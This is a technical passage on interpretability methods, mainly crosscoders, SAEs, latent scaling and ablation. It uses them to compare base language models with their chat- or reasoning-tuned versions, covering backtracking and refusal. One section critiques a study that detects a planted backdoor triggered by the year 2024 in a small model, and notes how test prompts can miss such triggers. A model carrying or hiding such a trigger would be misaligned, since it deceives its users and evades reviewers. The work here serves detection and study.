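The details also suggest that the new effect is largely a verbal habit. The tracing showed no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, and no latents for checking or doubting it. Removing both groups cut the length of answers by more than half but did not lower accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition problems called AIME25, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 percent. Writing "wait" and solving problems therefore seem to be partly separate results of the training.

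### New effect or new timing

Alternatively, a base model may already be able to backtrack, and fine-tuning may teach it when to do so. The later layers would then need no new response, and the firing would change instead, as with the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by using a reasoning model to determine when to steer a base model.

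They first trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort reasoning steps into about 15 categories. For each category, they searched for a steering vector that makes the base model likely to write the reasoning model's sentences in that category. They also trained a general vector on random samples of the reasoning model's text.

The base model then generated the answer. At each token, the researchers ran the reasoning model on the text so far, used the SAE to identify the most active category, and added that category's vector to the base model's activations. They tried several strengths for the vector and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. The table gives accuracy in the paper's first version, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH500).

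| Base and reasoning model | Test | Base | Steered base | Reasoning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version | GSM8K | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version | MATH500 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version | MATH500 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

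QwQ-32B is the only reasoning model here that learned through reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks reward correct answers. The others learned by imitating R1. With steering on only 12 percent of tokens, the base model closed nearly the whole gap to QwQ-32B. This is good evidence that the base model already had much of the ability.

It is weaker evidence that timing makes the difference. The general vector alone raised the same base model's MATH500 score to 76.8 percent, which accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points that steering gained. Adding randomly chosen categories raised it to 77.8 percent, so choosing the right category at the right moment added only 6.6 points. This estimate is rough, because the score of unsteered Qwen2.5-32B on the same test differs by 4 points between the last two rows of the table.

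The timing reading has little support in the two Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues report that category vectors and timing recover about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but about 11 percent for distilled ones. The three results for this Llama pair are −3.4, 1.2 and −5.5 percent, so steering brought practically no improvement to the base model. The search may have failed to find good vectors, so low recovery does not prove that the base model lacks the ability.

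Each reading may be right for a different kind of training. The evidence favours a new effect in the Llama pair and in the adapter study's Qwen pair, both of which involve distilled models. The best evidence for timing comes from models trained by reinforcement learning, but nobody has repeated Ward and colleagues' comparison on such models.

The experiments also test different things. Venhoff and colleagues searched for any vector that would make the base model reason. A base model could backtrack in response to such a vector but not in response to the one that Ward and colleagues used. In that case, the ability to backtrack would predate fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would have connected another direction to it, changing that direction's causal role.

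Zhu and colleagues add evidence that the ability exists before reasoning training. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model reflected on its own work in 0.6 percent of cases on MATH500. When the researchers gave it the reasoning model's text up to just before a "wait", the rate rose to 18.6 percent, while the reasoning model reflected almost every time. The right context brings out some reflection, as the timing reading predicts, but the pretrained model still reflects much less than the reasoning model on the same text.

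They also computed a reflection vector and strengthened the activations' existing component along it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.0 to 57.7 percent and answers became almost 80 percent longer. So later layers that never had reasoning training can use such a direction. However, the test measured accuracy and length, not the rate of "wait", and did not compare the same vector in two models, so it is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result.

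The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) agrees with the timing reading, inferring from the presence of backtracking directions in base models that these models already have certain reasoning abilities. The presence of a direction is not enough to show this, since Llama 3.1 8B has the direction, but adding more of it did not make the model backtrack in any way the researchers could detect.

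### Crosscoder latents for the same two models

One study comes close to testing the question on dictionary latents. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on layer 15 of the two Llama models that Ward and colleagues used. They estimated how much each latent contributes to the probability of "wait" in the reasoning model:

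$$\hat{m}_j(x) = f_j(x)\;\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{reasoning}} \cdot \nabla M^{\text{reasoning}}(x).$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of the "wait" tokens, and its gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which it changes with each coordinate of the activation. The estimate approximates how ablating the latent would change $M$. The researchers averaged this estimate over 620 texts that stop just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 latents that promote the word most and the 50 that suppress it most.

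Both lists contain many shared latents, as expected when most of the dictionary is shared, so a reviewer who examined only the latents exclusive to the reasoning model would miss part of what controls "wait". None of the 50 promoting latents is exclusive to the base model.

The researchers steered the reasoning model with all 100 latents on one arithmetic problem. Adding the suppressing latents delayed the first "wait", as expected, and some made the model start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. Adding the promoting latents often made the model repeat "wait" endlessly, but on average slightly delayed its first appearance, which the researchers attribute to excessive steering strength. Strong steering can therefore have quite different effects from those the gradient predicts.

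They did not steer the base model, so it is unknown whether the shared latents that promote "wait" in the reasoning model also do so in the base model. The same formula with the base model's gradient and decoder vectors would give a first estimate with little computation, although the joint value $f_j(x)$ would limit that estimate, as it does any ablation with a crosscoder.

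## Checks on when a shared latent fires

A shared latent in a crosscoder has one activation value per token, so researchers need another measurement to tell when its feature is present in each model. They can split the encoder's input, apply one SAE to both models, fit the latent's direction to each model's activations, or train an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations.

All four checks use the same example. Suppose a shared latent for harmful requests fires on 1,000 tokens of a test text. Of these, 680 are in ordinary chat turns (such as questions about crime novels), 300 are in code (such as comments on malware), and 20 are in requests that the chat model refuses. The feature is present in the chat model on all 1,000 tokens, but it is absent from the base model on the 20 in refused requests. Wherever the feature is present, it has strength 1.

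### Splitting the encoder's input

The cheapest check needs no new training. For each token, the researcher computes the two parts of the encoder's sum separately:

$$u_j^{\text{base}}(x) = \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad u_j^{\text{chat}}(x) = \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{a}^{\text{chat}}(x).$$

The averaging encoders of *Delta-Crosscoder* and Jiralerspong and Bricken produce both numbers anyway.

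If the encoder relies equally on both models, each contributes 0.5 on the 980 tokens where both have the feature. On the other 20, the base model's contribution drops to 0 and the chat model's stays at 0.5. To detect this drop, the researcher should compare each model's contribution with its own usual value, not with the other model's.

As noted earlier, the encoder may detect a feature from the chat model alone. The contributions are then 0 and 1 on all 1,000 tokens, and the check shows nothing. One way around this is to feed the same model's activation to both halves of the encoder:

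$$g_j^{m}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}) \cdot \mathbf{a}^{m}(x) + b_j\big).$$

With no bias, this method gives the right answer for both encoders in the example: 1 for each model on the 980 tokens, and 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model on the rest. It is extrapolated from the encoder's formula and is not established. It assumes the two models share coordinates, and it gives the encoder pairs of activations unlike those it was trained on. Each half of the encoder may also have learned to cancel interference that occurs only in its own model. For these reasons, a difference found this way is a reason to look further.

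### One SAE for both models

An ordinary SAE gives a separate value for each latent in each model. The researcher runs the same text through both models, applies the same SAE to both models' activations, and compares $f_j(\mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}(x))$ with $f_j(\mathbf{a}^{\text{chat}}(x))$ token by token. To check a particular crosscoder latent, the researcher must first find its counterpart in the SAE, for instance by decoder cosine similarity, which matches latents within one model fairly well.

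The search that found GPT-4o's toxic persona latent used the same values but averaged them over all tokens. Keeping a separate value for each token shows where the firing changed as well as by how much.

Activation similarity summarises the comparison as the cosine between the two lists of firing values. In the example it is 980/√(980 × 1,000) = 0.99, which barely reflects the change in the refusals. Computing it on the refusals alone doesn't help, because the base model's values there are all zero and the cosine is undefined. Activation similarity also stays the same if all of one model's values are multiplied by the same positive number. Researchers therefore also need the average squared firing value for each model in each context. In the refusals, this is 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model.

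This check depends on how well the SAE fits both models, and the method has failed in at least one case. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) applied an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version's activations. They could not interpret the latents that seemed most specific to the chat model.

They suggest several explanations. The chat format's special tokens may have interfered, the SAE may have been too small or undertrained, or the two models may differ too much. They had also trained the SAE on a mix of general text and chat, whereas the one for GPT-4o was trained only on pre-training text, and they had not filtered the latents by their causal effects. These explanations call for different remedies, and the post does not test them separately.

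### Latent scaling

Latent scaling goes back to the activations themselves. Minder and colleagues take the latent's firing values and its chat decoder vector, and find the multiple of this contribution that best fits each model's activations. For model $m$ and tokens $x_i$,

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{a}^{m}(x_i)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{a}^{m}(x_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

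The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

If the latent fires at strength 1 or not at all, and the decoder vector has length 1, β equals the strength of the feature times the share of tokens where the latent fires on which the model has the feature. A β of 0.5 can therefore mean that the feature is present at half strength on all of those tokens or at full strength on half of them.

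Minder and colleagues estimated the ratios for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens. In the crosscoder trained with the usual sparsity penalty, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67 percent) had a ν above 0.6, so they only looked exclusive to the chat model. Across five pairs of models, this proportion ranged from 50 to 98 percent with the usual penalty and from 0 to 13 percent with BatchTopK.

They used shared latents only for calibration, as examples of what a high ratio looks like, and list their lack of attention to shared latents as a limitation. But the same formula works for a shared latent, and a low ratio would be a direct sign of a change that the decoder norms had missed.

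### Fitting each context separately

A single ratio for all text has the same weakness as activation similarity. In the example, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1 and $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 980/1,000, so ν is 0.98, and nobody would single out a shared latent with that ratio. Any latent has this ratio if the base model lacks its feature on 2 percent of the latent's squared activation and otherwise has it at the same strength as the chat model.

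The formula also shows how to recover the difference. Divide the text into contexts $c$, and let $w_c$ be the share of the latent's total squared activation that falls in each. The overall fit is then a weighted average of the fits in the separate contexts:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \sum_c w_c\,\beta_{j,c}^{m}, \qquad w_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} f_j(x_i)^2}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

A context with a small weight can have any value without affecting the average much. Fitting β in each context removes the weights:

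| Context | Tokens | β, base model | β, chat model | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat turns | 680 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All text | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |

The crosscoder's joint value makes the difference even harder to see. In the earlier calculation with the sparsity penalty, a shared latent fired at 0.95 where both models had the feature but only at 0.45 where one did. With these values, the overall ratio in the example rises to 0.99 because the refusals get less weight. The ratio within the refusals is still 0, so fitting them separately still shows the difference.

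Interference from other features is a bigger problem in a narrow context. Suppose a feature for the assistant's turn is active in both models on every refusal, with strength 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the latent's direction. It adds 1 to the dot product in both models, so β on the refusals is 1 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, and ν is 0.5 instead of 0. Minder and colleagues expect some overlap of this kind even for latents that are truly specific to the chat model, which is why they use a ratio.

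Subtracting all the other latents' contributions before fitting β removes the interference, as long as the dictionary represents the interfering feature. Minder and colleagues do this to see what a latent adds to the rest of the reconstruction. But if, because of latent decoupling, another latent represents the same feature as the one being tested, the subtraction removes that feature too, so they also fit β to the reconstruction alone. A researcher should look at both results and at the two β values in each ratio, since ν becomes unstable when $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is close to zero.

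A shared latent needs another adjustment when its two decoder vectors point in different directions. Latent scaling uses the chat model's decoder vector for both models, so a feature that has only rotated looks weaker in the base model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each model's own decoder vector, after subtracting the contributions of the other latents.

When the fit covers all the text, this variant can hide differences between the models. Training without a sparsity penalty already gives each decoder vector roughly the best length for its own model, so both β values should be close to 1 on text like the training text, even if the base model has the feature half as often. Multiplying each β by the length of its vector makes the models comparable again. The variant is more informative within contexts, where a β far from 1 shows that the feature is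 stronger or weaker than the latent's average behaviour implies.

All these fits use only the tokens where the latent fires, so they would still miss any extension of the feature to inputs that the crosscoder's encoder does not recognise.

### Testing a contrast on new documents

With thousands of shared latents and several contexts, some ratios will be low by chance. Suvorikova and colleagues developed the statistics for a similar comparison, in which the SAEs stay fixed and the topic of the text changes. Their SAEs were all trained on one model, but their approach applies here because β also depends on averages over documents.

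They treat the document as the unit of observation, not the token. Twenty tokens from a single refusal are nearly one observation, because they share a topic and a wording. For each topic, they estimate the average mismatch $M$ in firing and the variance $V$ of each document's influence on it. With $N_g$ and $N_h$ independent documents on topics $g$ and $h$, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is

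$$\hat{M}_g - \hat{M}_h \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{V}_g}{N_g} + \frac{\hat{V}_h}{N_h}}.$$

For ν, the simplest equivalent is to resample whole documents many times, recompute the ratio in each context, and see how much the difference varies.

They also choose latents on one set of documents and measure them on another. For their small story model, they used half of the documents to pick the ten latents that contributed most to the difference between topics. On the other half, these ten accounted for 17 percent of the difference. Measuring them on the first half would have exaggerated their importance, because they ranked highest there partly by luck.

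The split also lowers the threshold for significance. The Bonferroni correction, which Suvorikova and colleagues use to test how latents in different dictionaries correspond, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 shared latents, a contrast has to exceed about 4.6 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. If we use the first half of the documents to narrow the list to 100 latents, a contrast in the second half has to exceed only about 3.5.

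When they gave no weight to the words that define a topic, which made up 3.4 percent of positions, 78 percent of the difference between topics remained. A safety review that tests a latent only on obvious keywords could therefore miss much of a change. In another experiment, rare documents with a large effect on the estimate made the confidence intervals far less reliable than their stated 95 percent. Harmful requests in general text are also rare and have a large effect on the estimate, so a researcher should collect many of them and treat them as a separate context.

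### SAEs on activation differences

In the fourth check, the researcher trains a new SAE on the difference $\mathbf{a}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}(x)$. In the example, the feature cancels out on the 980 tokens where the models agree and appears at full strength on the other 20. A latent for the feature would fire only on the new uses, and the researcher wouldn't need to guess the context in advance.

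A slight rotation of a common feature can matter more to training than these rare new uses. If the feature's direction in the chat model has a cosine of 0.98 with its direction in the base model, the difference on each of the 980 tokens has a squared length of 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. These tokens together contribute about 39 to the squared length the SAE is trained to reconstruct, compared with 20 from the tokens where the feature is new.

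Dumas and colleagues compared a difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder and with an SAE trained on the chat model alone, all at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. As Minder and colleagues had done, they added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, and the part it missed closed 30 percent.

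The difference SAE kept its advantage when the comparison included only latents with low ν values. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed about 10 to 20 percent of the gap, while the difference SAE closed between 40 and 60 percent. The difference SAE had more latents below these cut-offs, but a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 37 and 55 percent of the gap at the two cut-offs.

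These results show that the difference SAE captures more of what affects the chat model's later layers, but not how much of this consists of base-model features that the chat model uses in new contexts. Finding out would require checking whether the base model uses each latent's direction on other text, for instance by looking for a matching latent in an SAE trained on the base model.

Dumas and colleagues expect the chat SAE with latent scaling to miss latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts, and they expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific latents for these new uses. The first expectation follows from the weighted average above, although fitting β separately for each context would largely remove the problem. The second holds only if the new use is common enough for the crosscoder to learn a separate latent for it.

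In a crosscoder trained with the usual penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder cosine was above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. They conclude that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently. These pairs are evidence that firing can differ while the direction stays nearly fixed. However, the latents counted as exclusive, so a reviewer would have seen them.

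In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent with a cosine above 0.9 to any latent outside the chat-leaning part of the dictionary. They take this as a sign that decoupling is less of a problem there. But if a shared latent's new use in the chat model had split off into its own chat-only latent, the two latents should form such a pair. So either chat training rarely reuses features in this way at this layer, or the reused features remain inside the shared latents. Fitting β separately for each context on the shared latents could show which is true.

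A second study of the same layer, *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025), trained a difference SAE with 18,000 latents and found some related to jailbreaks, role-play and expressing uncertainty. A base model can presumably represent fictional characters already, so the role-play latent may well be a reused feature, but the study did not check this. The study was a two-week project and describes its findings as preliminary.

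The backdoor experiment in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* is weaker support than it appears. The year 2024 in the prompt triggered a backdoor planted in the small model SmolLM2-360M. The study scored each latent by how well its strongest 5 percent of activations picked out the 500 trigger prompts among 2,500 prompts. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

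Under this scoring rule, a latent counts as active on at most 125 prompts, so it can find at most a quarter of the trigger prompts and score at most 0.40. The difference SAE reached that maximum. The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad, because the best of its 30,720 latents scored lower than a latent that fired on 125 random prompts would (about 0.08). The crosscoder may have failed to train properly, since the study trained its dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and left the decoder lengths out of the crosscoder penalty.

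### Choosing the test inputs

All four checks compare the models on a sample of text, so they will show no change if that text does not trigger the difference. The backdoor is an extreme case. The researcher had planted its trigger, the year 2024, and so knew to include it in a fifth of the study's test prompts. A reviewer who did not know about it might use only prompts that mention other years or no year at all.

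Sampling more text is a poor way to study rare differences in when a latent fires. If a latent fires differently in one document in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such document. A sample needs about 300,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, and one is too few for a reliable estimate.

Kassem and colleagues looked for side effects of fine-tuning without using the fine-tuning data. They used crosscoders trained on about 200 million tokens of general text from the Pile or LMSYS. They later ran the fine-tuning data through the crosscoders and compared the latents it activated most with those they had identified from general text. The two sets overlapped only partly. For 40 percent of latents, the overlap in meaning was above 90 percent, and for the rest it was lower. They acknowledge that general text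 may not reflect narrow domains and that rare capabilities may require extra examples.

The start of a response and the chat format's special tokens should each be a separate context, because much of the known difference between base and chat models appears there. Minder and colleagues found that the two models' predictions differ more than three times as much over the first nine tokens of a response as over the whole response. They also found that replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on the special tokens alone reduced the difference in predictions at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents on all tokens.

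Another option is to select the positions where the base and chat models predict very different next tokens, as *SAE on activation differences* does. In one reply to an inappropriate translation request, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99 percent. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent after "you". So writing "you" was part of how the chat model avoided the request.

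This method finds places where a change matters, but only in the text the researcher supplies. The latent may also fire before the predictions diverge. For example, a latent for harmful requests may fire on the user's message, before the refusal begins. The search should include the tokens that lead up to the divergence.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one respect help show what a gap between the models depends on. One of Minder and colleagues' chat-only latents reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so a small change in wording can greatly change how strongly a latent fires. For a shared latent, the researcher would run both prompts through both models and measure the gap in firing between the models on each prompt. If the gap is 5 on a harmful request and 4 on a harmless one with nearly the same wording, most of it is unrelated to harm.

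## Checks on what a shared latent does

A feature can be present on the same tokens in two models and still have different effects, as the backtracking direction did in Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning version. Researchers can test whether this is true of a shared latent by removing its contribution in each model and comparing how the outputs change. The comparison needs several controls because removing the contribution can hide an effect or create one.

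### Ablating one latent in both models

Let A again be the base model and B its fine-tuned version. The procedure has four steps:

1. Both models read the same fixed text. If each wrote its own answers, they would soon be processing different tokens.
2. The researcher picks tokens on which the feature is present in both models, and records its strength $c_m(x)$ in each model $m$ separately. The crosscoder's joint value will not do, for the reasons given earlier.
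3. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from each model's activation, and runs that model's later layers with and without the subtraction.
4. The researcher compares the two changes in output, in both size and direction.

If $F_m$ stands for the later layers of model $m$, the change is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_m(x) = F_m\big(\mathbf{a}^m(x) - c_m(x)\,\mathbf{d}^m\big) - F_m\big(\mathbf{a}^m(x)\big).$$

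Adding the same number to every output score leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so the researcher should first subtract the average score from all the scores. The comparison then consists of two numbers, a ratio of sizes and a cosine:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_B\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_A\|^2}}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\delta}_A \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}_B]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_A\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_B\|^2}}.$$

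The cosine $s$ adapts the causal similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, who define it for two SAEs on one model.

Suppose the output consists of scores for "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe". Ablating the latent changes them by (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) in A and by (1, −2, 1) in B. Then $s$ is 1 and $r$ is 10, so the latent does the same thing in both models but ten times as strongly in B. If the change in B were (1, 1, −2) instead, $r$ would still be 10 but $s$ would be −0.5.

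Ablating a shared latent at one token is not enough to show what it does. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), 67.4 percent of the variance in ablation effects came from differences between positions where the same latent fired strongly. How late a token came in the text was only weakly correlated with effect size (−0.087 across 2,700 latents), so always choosing late tokens, for example, would not remove the variation. Using the same tokens in both models helps, but the researcher still needs many tokens from many documents.

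Suvorikova and colleagues give confidence intervals for differences in firing, but they state that causal comparisons require a separate analysis. Resampling whole documents is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the uncertainty of $r$ and $s$.

### Screening thousands of latents with gradients

Ablating 15,000 shared latents one at a time, on 1,000 texts and in two models, would take 30 million runs. A gradient gives a much cheaper first estimate. The researcher chooses a single number $M_m$ that summarises the output of model $m$, such as the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure", and approximates the effect of ablating latent $j$ by

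$$\hat{\delta}_{m,j}(x) = -\,c_{m,j}(x)\;\mathbf{d}_j^m \cdot \nabla M_m(x).$$

One backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient $\nabla M_m$ at every token of a text, and estimating each latent's effect then takes only a dot product. This replaces the 30 million runs with 2,000 forward and backward passes. Troitskii and colleagues used this kind of estimate, but only for the reasoning model.

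Choosing $M$ limits the search to a behaviour the researcher already has in mind. For a broader search, they can give each output score a random sign and use the sum of the signed scores as $M$ in both models. Averaged over many sets of signs, the squared estimate equals the squared size of the approximate change in a model's output, and the product of the two models' estimates equals the dot product of their changes. The screen can then estimate both $r$ and $s$ without anyone specifying a behaviour, but the estimates are noisy with only a few sets of signs.

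The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a latent's whole contribution. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and the ablated activation. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses ten points.

This estimate needs only a fixed number of passes for all latents because it shrinks them to zero together. As a result, the estimate for one latent partly reflects the absence of the others. Researchers should therefore confirm the candidates by actually ablating them. They should also ablate a random sample of the latents that the screen rejected, to estimate how many changed latents it missed.

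### Equal doses and matched controls

Removing a latent at its natural strength mixes two things, how strongly the feature is present and how the later layers respond to it. To compare only the responses, the researcher adds or subtracts the direction at an equal dose. Language models rescale the activation before each later layer uses it, so a vector of a given length matters less in a model with longer activations. The dose should therefore be a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of each model's average activation length:

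$$\alpha_m = \kappa\;\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{a}^m\|.$$

If the activations have an average length of 100 in A and 125 in B, a dose of 4 percent is 4 units in A and 5 in B. *SharedSAE* instead scaled its doses to each latent's natural strength in each model. That shows what the latent does at its usual level, but it brings differences in firing strength back into the comparison.

Testing a single dose can mislead, because responses often have thresholds. Suppose the direction triggers a refusal above 5 units in A and above 3 units in B. Only B refuses at a dose of 4, and both refuse at a dose of 8. A researcher who tried only the dose of 4 would conclude that the direction has no effect in A, while one who tried only 8 would see no difference between the models. Testing several doses would show that fine-tuning lowered the threshold.

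B may also be more sensitive to any disturbance. To check this, the researcher adds random vectors of the same length to both models. If $r$ is 3 for the latent and 2.5 for random vectors, only a factor of 1.2 is specific to the latent.

Random directions are a rather weak control, since most of them may have little effect on later layers. Other latents are a better control if they fire about as strongly as the ones being tested. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared each group of latents with random ones whose average strength was within a factor of two of the group's. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also matched how often the latents fire. In that study, ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B lowered the model's self-correction rate from 3.8 to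 2.8 percent. Ablating matched random latents, with the same prompts and random seeds, raised it to 4.2 percent.

When an ablation removes a group of directions, the control should also remove as much of the activation as the ablation does. *DecodeShare* (2026) matched its control directions to the ablated ones in number and in energy removed, which is the squared length of the removed part of the activation.

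### When ablation hides an effect

Ablating a latent may change little because another mechanism does the same job. Fine-tuning might connect an old latent to refusal and also create a second mechanism that produces a refusal when the first one fails. Ablating the latent in B would then have almost no effect, even though the latent has gained a new role. Adding the latent's direction on harmless prompts could still reveal that role, because this test removes nothing that the second mechanism would need to replace.

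Another latent in the same dictionary may also carry the same information. Cho and colleagues studied latents that fire on a single word and its variants. Ablating them lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than ablating the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across several models and dictionaries. But often the word remained easy to read from the activation itself. In Gemma 3 1B, the word's rank among all possible tokens stayed within twice its original rank for 91 percent of latents from one family of SAEs and for 68 percent from another. (The researchers read the ranks with the logit lens at the layer of the ablation, so later layers cannot have restored the word.)

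The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the dictionaries. This is a good reason to use one dictionary for A and B. With a separate SAE for each, a latent could seem to lose its effect only because the second SAE spreads the same information over more latents. The researcher should also ablate at the same layer in both models. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter.

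If other latents may also carry the feature, the researcher can ablate latents with similar decoder vectors as a group, or use directional ablation to remove everything along the feature's direction. Both methods also remove more unrelated information, so the researcher is more likely to attribute an effect to the feature when something else caused it.

### When ablation creates an effect

An intervention can also push a model into a state that never occurs on ordinary text. Suppose activations normally range from 0 to 10 along a direction in A, but only from 0 to 3 in B. Subtracting 5 from a token at 6 leaves A at 1, within its usual range. Subtracting 5 from a token at 2 leaves B at −3, where its later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the feature. The procedure therefore uses tokens on which the feature is present in both models, and sets the size of the intervention by the feature's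 strength in each model.

To help catch such cases, the researcher can measure whether the altered activation stays within the range seen on other text, and whether the effect fades smoothly as the intervention gets smaller. The researcher can also replace the latent's value with its average instead of zero, because zero may itself be unusual for a latent that is active most of the time. The subtraction should start from the true activation, because starting from the dictionary's reconstruction would add reconstruction error, which may differ between the models.

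When a model generates text itself, *DecodeShare* intervenes only on the tokens the model is writing and leaves its processing of the prompt unchanged. A changed answer then can't come from the intervention disrupting how the model processed the question.

### Separating changed firing from changed reading

If the ablation effect differs between the two models, the feature may be present at a different strength, or the later layers may respond to it differently. We can call these changed firing and changed reading. To tell them apart, the researcher takes the activations from either model and passes them through the later layers of either model. That gives four combinations of a source $s$ and a reader $t$:

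$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{s \to t}(x) = F_t\big(\mathbf{a}^s(x) - c_s(x)\,\mathbf{d}^s\big) - F_t\big(\mathbf{a}^s(x)\big), \qquad s, t \in \{A, B\}.$$

In the linear approximation this is $-c_s(x)\,J_t\,\mathbf{d}^s$, so the source determines the firing strength and the reader determines the response.

Suppose that ablating a shared latent lowers the refusal score on harmful requests by 0.6 points in model A and 6 points in model B. This could happen in at least three ways. The numbers in the following tables are invented, and each entry is the drop in the refusal score.

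**Changed firing.** The feature has strength 0.2 in A and 2 in B. Both models' later layers turn each unit into 3 points.

| Activations from | Later layers of A | Later layers of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |

**Changed reading.** The feature has strength 2 in both models, but the later layers turn each unit of strength into 0.3 points in A and 3 points in B.

| Activations from | Later layers of A | Later layers of B |
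|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 |
| B | 0.6 | 6 |

Both the feature's strength and its effect per unit differ between the models. The feature has strength 1 in A and 2 in B, and each unit is worth 0.6 points in A and 3 points in B.

| Activations from | Later layers of A | Later layers of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 |
| B | 1.2 | 6 |

Ablating the latent in each model separately gives only the top-left and bottom-right entries. These are the same in all three tables, so the mixed entries are needed to identify the cause. In the last table, the tenfold increase is a factor of 2 from firing multiplied by a factor of 5 from reading.

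The researcher must transfer the activations of all tokens in the text, not just the one under study, because later attention layers also use information from earlier tokens. The two models must also share coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do. Even then, the mixed combinations may behave oddly. If B's later layers predict ordinary text much worse from A's activations than from B's, the results for the mixed combinations mean little.

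A change elsewhere in the activation can look like a change in the latent's firing. Suppose the latent has strength 2 in both models, but the later layers respond to it only when a second feature is also present, and fine-tuning has made that second feature fire on harmful requests. The results would then look like the first table, although the latent's firing is unchanged. Measuring $c_A$ and $c_B$ directly would reveal this. Another test is to replace only the latent's contribution to A's activation with its contribution to B's. If the refusal score stays the same, the cause is in the other features.

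### Cross-model activation patching

The mixed combinations have a precedent in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), where Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues moved the outputs of attention heads, rather than dictionary latents, between models. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that each move information between tokens. The models had to remember which object was in each of seven boxes. For example, after reading that the apple is in Box F, and similar statements about the other boxes, a model had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66 percent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time.

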